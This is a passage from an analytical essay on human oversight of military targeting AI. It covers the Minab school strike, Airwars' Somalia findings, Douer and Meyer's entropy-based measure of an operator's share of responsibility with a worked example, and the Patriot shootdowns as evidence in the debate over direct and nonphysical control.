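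If Petraeus is right, the strike on the school involved the human decision that campaigners want for every attack. Even a conscientious reviewer might have approved it if the file listed the building as military and had no newer information. But reports of ignored warnings suggest somebody may have had better information. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much of the blame belongs to the software, the old data or the people who dismissed the warnings.

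US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. A second program could catch an outdated file if it draws on newer sources, such as recent images, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it relies on the same records.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, although supporters of such software often say that it protects civilians. Harm increased when the United States introduced AI there, though a change in the campaign could also have caused the increase. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. An armed force that doesn't investigate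 its strikes can't tell whether its reviewers are catching mistakes.

### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Engineers have tried to put a number on how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. Their measure asks how uncertain the outcome remains once the machine's output is known:

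Human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Y is the machine's classification, and Z is the outcome, either a strike or no strike. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the machine's classification always predicts the outcome, the operator's share is zero.

Suppose software recommends a strike in half of all cases, and an operator reverses 5% of its recommendations, equally often in each direction. Strikes still follow in half of the cases, so H(Z) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

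H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The operator's share is therefore about 29%. It is much larger than 5% because entropy gives extra weight to rare surprises. The same calculation for other operators gives:

| Recommendations reversed | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.1% | about 1% |
| 1% | about 8% |
| 5% | about 29% |
| 50% | 100% |
| All | 0% |

The measure captures influence, not the quality of the operator's judgement. The operator who approves every red box rightly scores zero, but one who ignores the screen and tosses a coin scores 100%. An operator who does the opposite of every recommendation also scores zero, because the machine's output still predicts what will happen. The measure also averages over many cases, so an operator who reverses one recommendation in a thousand scores about 1%, even if that reversal prevents a strike on a school.

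Douer and Meyer modelled a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is and has some independent information. If the machine can tell targets from other objects more than twice as well as the operator can, the operator's share of influence over the result falls below 20%. At more than three times as well, it is close to zero. A rational operator should rely on the machine this much, so a low share doesn't necessarily indicate automation bias. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because the person may carry the blame with little influence over the result.

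The share was the same whether the operator had to approve each strike or could only veto it, partly because the model leaves out time. A real operator who must approve a strike can take longer to decide, while one with a veto may run out of time to use it. The model also assumes stable conditions, which are rare in war.

The formula also favors direct control by design. It counts everything in the machine's output as the machine's contribution, including the target profile a commander approved and the area a planner chose. Wood's commander, who sets all the limits and then launches a weapon nobody can recall, would score zero for the strike. A proponent of nonphysical control would say that the formula measures the wrong people.

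### What the failures mean for each side

The Patriot and Minab cases count against the idea that being able to approve or stop a strike amounts to controlling it. They give practical support to Schwarz's philosophical doubts about such operators. Human checks can still be useful, since the cadets rejected more than nine in ten of the AI's wrong recommendations. But the cadets had a clear picture and a guide to check it against, and they had formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. A rule that requires only a human decision doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

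These failures give little support to nonphysical control, because limits set beforehand failed in the same cases. Engineers had written Patriot's classification rules and commanders had chosen automatic mode, but their choices did not allow for so many friendly aircraft. The standby order, another limit that commanders set in advance, contributed to the second shootdown. Wood could reply that his kind of control requires users who understand their weapon, and these users didn't. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the US Army had operated Patriot for almost twenty years by then, so the requirement is evidently hard to meet.

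Removing the operators would not have saved either aircraft, since the Patriot system would have fired anyway in automatic mode. Requiring approval for every shot might have saved them, but it could also have let a ballistic missile through. None of the nine missiles that Patriots engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The evidence is weakest on what difference a human check makes, which is what the two sides most need to know. None of these studies compares the same weapon in the same conditions with and without a human check, and the accidents provide no evidence about the strikes that operators rightly stopped. Armed forces could collect some of this evidence by recording every recommendation, every reversal and what investigators later found at the site. In exercises, they could also insert known errors among the recommendations and count how many the operators catch.
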